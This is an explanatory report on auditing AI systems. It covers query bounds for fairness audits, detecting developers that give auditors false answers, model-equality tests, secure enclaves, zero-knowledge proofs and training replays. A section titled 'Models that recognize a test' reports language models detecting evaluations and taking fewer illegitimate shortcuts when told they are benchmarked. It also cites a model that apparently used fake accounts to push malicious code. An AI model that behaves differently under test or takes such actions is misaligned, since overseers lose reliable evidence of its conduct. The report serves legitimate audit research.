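|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε, for every h in H that matches the answers to S

The answers therefore have to determine the gap for every model the developer could still be using, but they don't have to show which one it is using.

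Suppose a hiring tool is one of five models, and the only applicants are two women, Ann and Beth, and two men, Carl and Dan.

| Model | Ann | Beth | Carl | Dan | Men's rate minus women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select | Select | Select | Select | 0 points |
| 2 | Select | Reject | Select | Reject | 0 points |
| 3 | Reject | Select | Select | Reject | 0 points |
| 4 | Select | Reject | Select | Select | 50 points |
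| 5 | Reject | Reject | Select | Select | 100 points |

The developer is using Model 2, and the auditor queries Ann and Carl. The tool selects both, so the auditor estimates a gap of zero, which happens to be right. But Models 1 and 4 would have given the same answers. The developer could switch to Model 4, which has a 50-point gap, and the auditor would not detect the change by repeating the two queries.

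If the auditor had queried only Dan, the tool would have rejected him, leaving Models 2 and 3 as the possibilities. The auditor couldn't tell which was in use, but both have a gap of zero, so switching between them wouldn't change the estimate.

Yan and Zhang calculate the smallest number of queries that is always enough by working backwards. For any set V of models still possible,

Cost(V) = 0, if the gaps in V differ by at most 2ε

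Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V after answer y to query x), otherwise

The auditor picks the query x whose least helpful answer y leaves the fewest further queries to make. For the five models and a tolerance of 10 points, the auditor needs at most three queries. The auditor always needs all three if the tool is Model 4, because only Beth's result rules out Model 1, only Dan's rules out Model 2 and only Ann's rules out Model 5.

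The table compares the resources the methods need, leaving out constant factors. N is the number of models in the family, K is the number of possible inputs, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. M is the largest number of wrong predictions a learning program can make before it has learned the model. For one standard program, M is log₂ N.

| Method | Queries | Holds after a switch? |
|---|---|---|
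| Random sampling, to estimate the current gap | 1/ε² | Not necessarily |
| Best strategy without random choices | Cost(H), which is at most (1/ε²) × ln N | Yes |
| Practical randomized method | Cost(H) × M × ln(NM/δ) × ln K | Yes, with probability 1 − δ |

With a million possible models, ln N is about 14, so the bound on the number of queries the best strategy needs is about 14 times the number needed for simple estimation. Finding that strategy takes an infeasible amount of computing for large families of models, and Yan and Zhang prove that even computing a good approximation of the number of queries it needs is infeasible under a standard assumption about hard problems.

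The practical method starts with a guess at the model. The auditor finds a small set of queries that would determine the gap if the guess were right, then sends them to the developer. If an answer contradicts the guess, the auditor makes a new guess and repeats the process. The audit ends when all the answers match the current guess.

The guarantee can still require far more queries than an estimate. In a case based on one of the paper's examples, a tool rejects everyone in one group and could make any combination of decisions about a million people in the other. About 24 random queries are enough to estimate the gap in acceptance rates to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence. Guaranteeing the same precision after a switch takes 500,000 queries, because the developer could reverse its decision on anyone the auditor didn't ask about.

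### Models that can fit any answers

That example is difficult because the model is completely flexible, so an answer about one person reveals nothing about anyone else. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove a general result for such models. If the auditor queries a share q₁ of one group and q₀ of the other, the range of gaps that remain possible has a width of

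2 − (q₁ + q₀)

The gap can run from −100 to +100 points, so the range of possible values is at most 200 points wide. After an auditor has queried 10% of each group, the range is still 180 points wide. Reducing the uncertainty to 5 points either way would mean querying 95% of everyone.

The formula depends on how many people the auditor queries in each group, but not on which people. A random sample with the same number of people from each group therefore gives the same guarantee as the best deliberate selection. The same is true for an auditor who doesn't know the family of models, since they must then treat any set of decisions as possible.

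Random sampling still measures the current gap well if the answers are honest, and adaptive querying can measure it with fewer queries. But neither can guarantee what a completely flexible model will do after a switch.

Godinot and colleagues also measured how much the guarantee weakens for common models. They tested 500 settings of linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees on three data sets of 395 to 22,268 people each. For each setting, they queried a random 10% of the data and calculated how far the gap could move without contradicting the answers. The range grew with the model's capacity (its ability to fit arbitrary answers), and nearly reached the maximum of 2 on two of the data sets.

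On the two larger data sets, the most accurate settings had relatively low capacity, so a developer that wanted accurate predictions would usually get a model that was easy to audit. But a developer that wanted to frustrate auditors would lose little accuracy, because in most cases the hardest setting to audit was less than 1% less accurate than the best one.

The experiments used small models of tabular data, so they don't measure the problem for language models. The researchers argue that large models in general can fit a limited set of answers while remaining accurate elsewhere, and that random sampling is again the best an auditor can do. They conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates that let a developer prove a property of its model.

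### False answers during the audit

Yan and Zhang's guarantee doesn't cover a developer that runs one model for the auditor and another for its customers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor with only one source of answers cannot detect this if the false answers satisfy the criterion.

Their proof considers whether any set of answers to the auditor's queries would pass the audit. If none would, the audit fails every developer, so it can't clear a compliant one. If some set would pass, a dishonest developer can return it, and the auditor receives exactly what a compliant developer might have sent. Sending more queries through the same interface doesn't help.

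An auditor can't solve the problem by asking the developer for supporting evidence either. A company can publish a biased sample of its decisions as proof of fairness. It can also manipulate its explanations of individual decisions. According to the 2025 paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, a platform can beat a detector that Shamsabadi and colleagues proposed in 2022, because the detector relies entirely on information the platform already has. The auditor needs some knowledge that the developer didn't supply and can't see.

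### Checking answers against prior knowledge

That paper proposes using cases whose correct answers the auditor already knows. For a moderation filter, these could be posts that plainly should or should not stay up. The auditor assumes that an honest model's error rate on these cases would be below some threshold τ, and flags the developer if the error rate in its answers is higher than τ.

The test works because faking fairness usually lowers accuracy. If the real model favors one group, the developer has to change some answers to hide this, and many of the changed answers will be wrong. But if the real model's error rate is below the threshold, the developer can falsify some answers without failing the test. With a threshold of 10% and a real error rate of 6%, the developer could change just under 4% of the answers with no risk of detection.

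The probability of detection also depends on δ, here the distance between the correct answers and the nearest set of answers that treats the groups equally. When δ equals τ, detection is certain in the paper's model. When δ is zero, the correct answers already treat the groups equally, so false answers can look as accurate as honest ones and the test never detects them.

The auditor must also keep its cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a developer can always find answers that look both fair and honest if it knows what the auditor expects. A public benchmark is therefore a poor basis for this check. Reusing the same private cases every year may cause a similar problem, since the developer has already seen the inputs.

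The researchers simulated the check with models that predicted employment from American census data and models that predicted facial attributes from photographs of celebrities. Without a detection threshold, the simulated platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. They then set the threshold at the error rate of the best model they had trained and increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. The gap a platform could hide shrank to zero in only one of four cases, predicting whether a person was smiling. That task is easy enough that honest models have similar error rates, which allows a tight threshold. In the other three, a platform could still hide some unfairness however many queries the auditor sent.

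An honest developer can also fail this check. The researchers faked fair answers using standard techniques for making a model fairer. A developer that applied these techniques to its real model, at some loss of accuracy, could give the same answers as one that applied them only for the audit. The theory rules this out by assuming that every honest model stays under the threshold. An auditor with only this test should therefore treat a high error rate as a reason to investigate, not as proof of misreporting.

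### Comparing the answers with a second source

A more direct check is to compare the developer's answers with evidence of what users receive, such as results the auditor has scraped from the public site. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues work out how to do this when the two sources don't match perfectly, in their paper on imperfect sources, which they posted in 2023 and have since rewritten.

If they should match exactly, as when an official interface returns the same posts as a website, one unexplained difference is enough to raise an alarm. Often the match is less certain. A hiring tool's official interface might include each applicant's sex, while the public application form asks only for a name. The auditor can infer sex from first names, but will sometimes be wrong. The test therefore has to allow for some mismatches from an honest developer:

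1. The auditor measures how often the matching method is wrong, using outside data such as a census.
2. The auditor compares a number of official answers with the second source and counts the mismatches.
3. If the count is higher than matching errors would plausibly produce, the auditor flags the developer for misreporting.

The researchers' method for French names is right 94.2% of the time, so an honest developer would produce about seven mismatches on average in 127 comparisons. The auditor can keep the risk of a false accusation below 5% by accusing the developer only if there are 13 or more mismatches.

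In a simulation using income data, the real model selected women at 24% of the rate for men, below the required 80%. The simulated platform looked compliant once it falsely reported about 32% of women's rejections as acceptances, so an auditor with only one source would have passed it. With 127 comparisons out of a total of 750 queries, the two-source test detected the false answers 70% of the time, and with around 340 comparisons it detected them close to 100% of the time. But when the total is fixed, each query used to check honesty makes the estimate of the gap between men's and women's selection rates less precise.

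The second source is useful only if the developer doesn't control it, and the developer must also have no part in measuring the matching method's accuracy. If it could persuade the auditor that the method is wrong 30% of the time, its false answers would look like ordinary matching errors, and the researchers prove that the test would lose its power. A matching method that really is very inaccurate also weakens the test. In their simulations, methods with accuracy below about 92% could reveal only large manipulations.

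A mismatch shows that the official answers differ from what users get, but not that the system breaks the rule being audited. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore keep the test for misreporting separate from the test for unfairness. A legislature could set different penalties for misreporting and unfairness, so that a developer can be punished for deceiving the auditor even when the underlying violation is hard to prove.

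### Unannounced queries through ordinary accounts

The auditor can also create a second source of evidence by sending unannounced queries through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers with those from the official interface. This is the closest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road.

Because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, the auditor can compare violation rates but not individual answers. If 5 of 1,000 official answers break a rule and 20 of 1,000 answers to ordinary accounts do, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a different safety filter or a newer version of the model, so the auditor should ask the developer for one before alleging deceit.

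The main assumption is that the developer can't tell which accounts belong to the auditor. If it can, it can give them special treatment too, and the auditor will get the same false answers from both sources. The researchers recommend that auditors make their accounts hard to identify, though a developer could still single them out.

Sending queries one at a time, mixed with customers' queries, also helps because the developer has to decide how to answer each without knowing what comes next. If it received the whole set at once, it could consider all its answers together before replying.

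Ordinary accounts give only black-box access, and a provider may limit how many queries each account can send, which makes rare differences between the public interface and the dedicated audit interface hard to find. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues want the law to guarantee auditors access to the public interface, because they think the AI Act and the Digital Services Act focus too much on dedicated ones.

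### Models that recognize a test

All these checks compare what the developer gives the auditor with what it gives customers. They can miss a language model that treats test prompts differently from real ones, because the official interface and an ordinary account may lead to the same model, which can recognize an artificial prompt through either.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The real records came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's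 traffic.

The pattern also holds for models that anyone can download. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models detect tests better. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models within months.

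Other models may recognize a test without mentioning it, as Claude did in Anthropic's coding test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found internal activity that distinguished test prompts from real conversations in all six open models studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The difference in activity may partly reflect the style of the prompts, since school mathematics problems don't look much like ordinary chats.

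A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to the verdict only if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, so an auditor who relied on them could wrongly fail a compliant developer. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a wrong description had the opposite effect from a correct one.

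The newest measurement, from 11 November 2026, points toward false passes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to take an illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the added line | With the added line |
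|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% of runs | 53% of runs |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% of runs | 7% of runs |

If a specification allowed shortcuts in at most 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass only with the added line. The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one artificial task, so neither percentage is an estimate of how the model behaves with customers. The result is still compatible with OpenAI's, because the line gave the model some idea of what the benchmark was measuring.

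A real improvement can also be hard to confirm when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found that some newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in safety tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would not be reliable.

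A run of 299 clean answers therefore rules out a 1% violation rate only on prompts like those in the test. To extend that claim to customers' prompts, an auditor needs evidence that the model treats them the same way as test prompts. Without that evidence, the verdict on ordinary use depends on what the auditor presumes.

Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognizable each test is alongside its results. An auditor with white-box access can also suppress the model's internal activity associated with recognizing a test and check whether its behavior changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which doing this changed behavior relevant to safety.

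An auditor could avoid the problem of artificial prompts by sampling records of real use and grading them against the specification. OpenAI already monitors its models during deployment as well as testing them, according to *How we measure alignment* (2026). But the developer holds the records, so the auditor would need an independent way to confirm that they are complete.

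## Checking that the right system was examined and was built as claimed

An auditor can get honest answers and still judge the wrong model if the developer gives customers a cheaper one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that save a provider money and are invisible to customers. They include switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely, cutting the time the model spends reasoning, and reusing an old answer to a similar request.

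An auditor needs separate evidence to check promises about training, such as a promise not to use patients' records, because a model's outputs reveal little about how the developer built it.

### Comparing the answers from two interfaces

The cheapest check on a model's identity needs only outputs. The auditor sends the same prompts to a reference copy of the model and to the public interface, then tests whether the answers could come from one distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) sets this up as a choice between P = Q and P ≠ Q, where P is the reference copy's distribution of answers and Q is the interface's. One way to measure the difference is

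MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference copy, y and y′ are answers from the interface, and k scores how similar two answers are, for example by counting the positions where their characters match. If the two models are the same, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from one source, and the total is zero apart from sampling noise. To set the false-alarm rate at 5%, the auditor can shuffle the source labels many times, recompute the total each time, and raise an alarm only if the original total is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

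*DiFR* (2025) describes another test that takes one answer per prompt from the interface and typically 100 from the reference model. The auditor scores how expected each answer is under the reference model, then ranks the interface's answer among the reference model's. If the interface is serving the reference model, every rank is equally likely. The test requires grey-box access to the reference model because the auditor needs its output probabilities.

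The number of prompts needed depends on how different the substitute is and how often the developer uses it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rank for an identical model is 0.5. If a cheaper model moves it to 0.6, about 66 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting the switch, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the developer sends only a tenth of requests to the cheaper model, the average moves to 0.51 and the auditor needs about 6,500 prompts. An auditor who repeats the test every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

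As with a difference in violation rates, a mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as an added filter. An auditor of a closed model also has to get the reference copy from the developer. The test can then show whether customers receive what the auditor received, which is usually what the auditor needs to know.

### Committing to a model

A developer can make switching easier to detect by committing to its weights before the audit. It runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and publishes the string. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of weights with the same string. Anyone who later receives the weights can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published string.

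For a large model, the developer can hash the weights in pieces, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one string is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer reveal one piece and prove it belongs to the whole. With a million pieces, the proof takes 20 extra hashes.

A commitment doesn't show which weights a server is running. An auditor could inspect the committed weights in a secure room while customers got answers from a different model. Showing that the answers came from the committed weights requires either secure hardware or a mathematical proof.

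### Running the test inside secure hardware

Some processors can create an enclave, a sealed area of the machine with encrypted memory that even the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. The chip contains a secret key that it uses to sign statements about the software inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to let a developer and an auditor who distrust each other run a test together:

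1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from a public software image. The chip signs a statement that identifies the image and contains a new encryption key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends in its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The enclave hashes both, runs the test and outputs one overall result.
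5. The chip signs a record that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes the record in a public log.

The auditor tests the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. The developer can later serve customers from an enclave that loads only weights whose hash matches the audited model's. Each customer then gets a signed record linking the answer to that model.

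The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's enclaves, which required ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run language models. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU.

This is still cheap for a small audit. If 299 answers average 300 tokens, the enclave takes about 14 hours and costs about $5. Model size is a bigger obstacle. The researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each to fit the enclave's memory, and the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 58.9% to 51.4%. A signed record can show that the compressed copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

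Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it promises for its H100 chip. This exclusion matters more in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing, because the company under audit may own the building that houses the chip. The auditor can reduce the risk by running the test in a data center that the developer doesn't control. Running it on hardware from several makers makes the result harder to forge, but then breaking any one enclave is enough to leak the weights or the questions.

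### Proving a result without revealing the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor doesn't need to trust a chip maker. The developer runs the committed model and produces a file that lets anyone confirm the result without learning the weights.

To create the file, the developer first turns every step of the calculation into equations between whole numbers. For example, to prove that 17 divided by 5 rounds down to 3, the developer supplies the remainder, 2. The auditor's program then checks that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that 2 is less than 5.

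A large model needs hundreds of billions of such values, so the auditor can't check them one at a time. The proof combines them into polynomials, which the auditor's program tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the program picks a point at random from N possibilities, a false claim passes with probability at most d/N. With a degree of a million and 10³⁷ possible points, that is at most one in 10³¹. Random numbers mixed into the proof keep the weights hidden.

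Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, turn this into an audit:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores will pass.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test questions and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer returns the score with a proof that the committed model earned it.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is in the passing range.

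The developer has to commit before seeing the questions, so it can't tune the model to them. The score could measure the gap between two groups or how often the model refuses dangerous requests, so the method fits many of the criteria that an auditor can write as a formula. For a 512-token test of a model with 13 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues estimated that proving would take 131 seconds and checking under half a second. They added up separate measurements of each operation on synthetic data and did not run a complete audit.

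#### What proofs cost

Proofs have only recently become practical for large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured a 341-fold overhead for an older system, zkLLM, compared with running a 7-billion-parameter model without a proof. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) still called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters computationally prohibitive.

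Two systems published in November 2026 have made that judgment out of date. Anthropic and its collaborators built one of them, FlashProve, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. This appears to be the largest model for which anyone has measured the cost of a full proof. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the other system and compares the two. The table combines figures from *Sable* with figures from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

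| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the tested model | 400 billion | 32 billion |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token that follows a given text | Every token of an answer, including random choices |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Cost relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
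| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The relative overheads aren't directly comparable because each project used a different baseline. FlashProve also takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, once per model.

These costs are low enough for an audit. Sable's proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so proofs for 299 requests would cost about $19, a small addition to the roughly $1,500 for expert grading. But a company that proved every answer would need dozens of times its present computing power. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, sampling for a continuous high volume of requests, and secure hardware where the parties are willing to trust it.

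Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

A developer can save computing power by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run of this method on a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a 7-billion-parameter model's intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof.

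Sampling gives a weaker guarantee. With Song's default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the calculation and still pass. Those settings require 315 samples, and limiting falsification to a tenth of the calculation requires 2,073. The numbers are high because Song assumes a dishonest provider can secretly retry an enormous number of times until the samples miss the false parts. An auditor who picks the samples after the developer has committed can prevent this and needs far fewer samples.

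#### What the proofs leave out

FlashProve and Sable both prove whole-number calculations, while companies normally serve their models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. According to Solberg, Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differs from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Unless the developer also serves customers the whole-number version, the proof is about a close copy of the product. Song's method works with the original arithmetic and allows for rounding, but Song has tested it mostly on much smaller models.

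A proof that the committed weights turned an input into an output doesn't show who wrote the input. During an audit, a developer could add a hidden instruction to be especially careful, and the proof would still be valid. Song's method prevents this by making the developer commit to hidden instructions and to the model's hidden reasoning. It doesn't cover text from other models or the decisions of outside classifiers, so a developer could still run a strict safety filter for the auditor and a loose one for customers. An auditor who wants to judge the product should therefore have the developer commit to the instructions, filters and settings as well as the weights. A secure hardware enclave can run all of them together.

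The software may also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers verified the protocol's security with Lean, a proof-checking program. But according to Pogorelec, the program that produces the proofs hasn't been formally verified, and the developers don't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. These proofs can show which model gave an answer, but rules on pace would probably also limit how developers train their models, and checking training takes different evidence.

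### Proving what went into training

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends zero-knowledge proofs to training. The developer commits to each item of training data, then proves every training step from a random or public starting model to the final weights. An auditor can then ask a question about the data or the model, such as whether the training set contains a certain photograph. The developer returns the answer and a second proof that it is correct.

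Without the first proof, a developer could commit to a clean set of photographs, prove that the set contains nothing forbidden, and then train on a different set.

The researchers worked with small image classifiers and film recommenders:

| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Whether a recommender ranks an item lower than it should, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
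| Whether 1,020 training images resemble a copyright holder's work | $108 |
| How a recommender would differ if trained on changed inputs | $8,456 |

The last audit is expensive because the developer has to prove two complete training runs. The researchers ran the training but only estimated the cost of proving it. They note that even $8,456 is less than 0.1% of the $13 million that the average S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit, though those companies are much larger than a film recommender.

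The method is far too slow for a frontier model. Liang and colleagues cite another system, Kaizen, that needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and Llama 4 Maverick is about 40,000 times larger than that network. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes research on proofs of training as only beginning to produce prototypes.

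Narrower claims take less computation to prove. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model to a single data set in 0.84 seconds, without proving each training step. Liang and colleagues also leave training out of the proof and prove only how the finished model performs. A good score is weak evidence about the training data, because models trained on different data can get the same score.

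Even a complete proof of training depends on the data being what the developer says it is. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that their method doesn't detect poisoned data, meaning data that someone has altered to corrupt the model. The method also reveals the model's architecture, which some developers treat as a trade secret.

### Replaying parts of the training run

An auditor can check a much larger training run by repeating small parts of it:

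1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and everything else needed to resume from that point.
2. The developer commits to every checkpoint and to the data and settings it used between them.
3. After the developer has committed, the auditor picks some segments at random.
4. For each one, the auditor starts from the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

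Suppose the run has 10,000 segments and the developer falsified 100 of them (1%). An auditor who replays 299 segments has about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified segment, by the same calculation that gives 299 clean queries for a 1% violation rate. The replay takes about 3% of the computing power used in training, so if training cost $100 million, the replay would cost about $3 million.

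If the developer falsified only one segment, the auditor has a 3% chance of replaying it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to replay 9,500 segments, which costs nearly as much as training the model again. One segment may be enough to hide forbidden training. For example, the developer could pause after segment 6,000, train the model on forbidden medical records, and record the result as the outcome of ordinary training in segment 6,001. Every other segment would replay correctly, because each replay starts from the developer's own checkpoint.

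The auditor can improve the odds of catching forbidden training by measuring how much the weights changed in every segment, then replaying the most unusual segments and a random sample. This takes much less compute than repeating all the training, but a careful developer could spread the forbidden training over many segments so that none stands out.

Shorter segments also reduce the compute needed for the replay. If the developer saves 100,000 checkpoints and 1% of the segments are still false, replaying 299 segments takes 0.3% of the training compute. But storage then becomes a problem. At two bytes per weight, the weights alone in one checkpoint of a 400-billion-parameter model take 800 gigabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints take 8 petabytes and 100,000 take 80.

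#### When an honest replay doesn't match

An honest developer's checkpoint may still differ slightly from the auditor's result, because computers round numbers as they calculate. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each small number disappears in the rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Solberg notes that a model's results can change with the software, the number of inputs processed together and the order of the additions. During training, each small difference also affects later steps.

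The auditor therefore can't just compare hashes, since the smallest difference in the weights would change them completely. The auditor has to compare the weights and decide how large a difference to accept. If an honest segment exceeds the tolerance only once in a thousand replays, 299 replays have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. To keep that chance below 5%, the false alarm rate per segment has to be under about one in 6,000. The auditor can estimate normal variation by replaying the same segments several times on different machines, but should not rely on the developer's estimate, because an exaggerated one would make cheating harder to detect.

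A loose tolerance is risky even if each permitted difference is tiny. In each segment, a developer could move the weights one ten-thousandth of the way toward a forbidden result. Each change might pass as rounding error, but after 10,000 segments the weights would have reached that result.

Liang and colleagues mention research on making training reproducible. If the developer fixes the software, the type of chip and the order of every operation, an honest replay can match the original run exactly, so comparing hashes is enough. But the auditor needs the same software and type of chip as the developer. For a frontier model, the auditor may have to run the replay on the developer's machines, and would then need a way to check that those machines report the true results.

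## Checking what the company did, and writing the opinion

Most of the rules in the Illinois audit concern what people at the company did, such as whether anyone read the safety results before approving a release. Hashes, proofs and replays can't establish this, though they can help an auditor establish which model a developer trained and served. The evidence is mainly the company's own records, so the auditor compares records that different people or machines made for different purposes. A developer would have to alter all of them consistently to hide a violation.

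| Promise | Record to start from | Record to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Run certain tests before release | Computing logs, which list every test run | Published test results |
| Restrict access to the weights | Log of everyone who opened or copied them | Written approvals |
| Report serious incidents by a deadline | Security alerts, user complaints and staff messages | Register of incidents and reports to the state |
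| Follow its own release rules | Deployment log, with the time each model went live | Dated sign-offs and the results they cite |

An auditor who starts from the wrong record can miss what the company omitted. Starting from the incident register, the auditor can confirm that the company reported the listed incidents on time, but won't find an incident that staff left off the list. Similarly, an auditor who starts from published results won't learn that the company ran a test five times and reported only the best run.

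### Following one promise through the company

Suppose a developer's security policy promises to "restrict access to model weights." The auditor first needs a criterion for judging whether the developer did so. In this example, a second person must have given written approval before a finished model's weights were copied in at least 99% of cases during the year, and security staff must have reviewed every exception within seven days.

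The auditor reads the policy and its version history to see whether the rule was in force all year, who could approve a copy, and which storage the rule covered. This can expose a gap before testing begins. For example, if the policy covers finished models but not the checkpoints saved during training, someone could steal a nearly finished model without breaking the rule.

The auditor next checks the access log, which might list 1,200 copies. A program can check every copy for prior approval, so the auditor doesn't need a sample. Suppose the program finds prior approval for 1,194 copies, or 99.5%. Some questions need a human reader, such as whether each approver knew the reason for the copy. For those, if the auditor reads a random sample of 59 approvals and finds no faults, they can rule out a fault rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

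The log could be incomplete. Suppose each copy is 800 gigabytes, so the 1,200 logged copies come to 960 terabytes. If the developer rents its storage and the bill shows 1,000 terabytes of transfers, the extra 40 terabytes could be 50 unlogged copies. In that case, only 95.5% of copies would have had approval, and the developer would fail. The extra transfers could also be something harmless, such as training data, so the auditor has to ask what was transferred.

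The auditor interviews engineers and approvers separately and asks what they do when they are in a hurry. Staff may recite the official rule, so an interview proves little on its own, but it can help the auditor decide where to look. If an engineer mentions an emergency account that the team used during an outage in August, the auditor can check whether the log covers that account.

Finally, the auditor tests the control by watching an employee without permission try to copy a dummy file from the same storage, and another employee try to approve their own request. Both attempts should fail and trigger an alert. The auditor still needs the log, because a block that works in December may not have worked in March. But if nobody tried to steal anything during the year, the log can't show whether the block would have stopped a theft.

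If the developer meets every other requirement, it passes even with six unapproved copies. Any of the six could have been the theft the policy is meant to prevent, so the seven-day reviews matter more than the percentage.

### From submitted evidence to a published opinion

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, adapt the procedure of financial auditors to AI, and have used it for audits under New York City's hiring law. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar process for whole frontier companies. Combined, the two proposals run roughly as follows:

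1. The auditor and the developer sign a contract that sets the scope, the criteria and each side's duties.
2. The auditor learns how the system and the company work, through a questionnaire or interviews.
3. The developer submits its evidence.
4. The auditor tests the evidence against each criterion, and widens the inquiry where something looks wrong.
5. The developer reads a draft and can correct factual errors or supply evidence that the auditor missed. The auditor records any objections and how they were resolved.
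6. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, receives the full report. The public receives a summary or a redacted version.

Lam and colleagues prefer that the developer run the technical tests and the auditor judge their quality. They argue that this is more efficient for a company with its own audit team, and that auditors who run the tests themselves may be less able to judge them objectively. They accept that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Since a developer can choose which results to submit, an auditor should repeat at least a sample of the tests.

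A developer may also refuse to hand something over. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavorable conclusion when a developer refuses access without an adequate reason. Otherwise, a refusal could protect the developer in the same way that missing data can.

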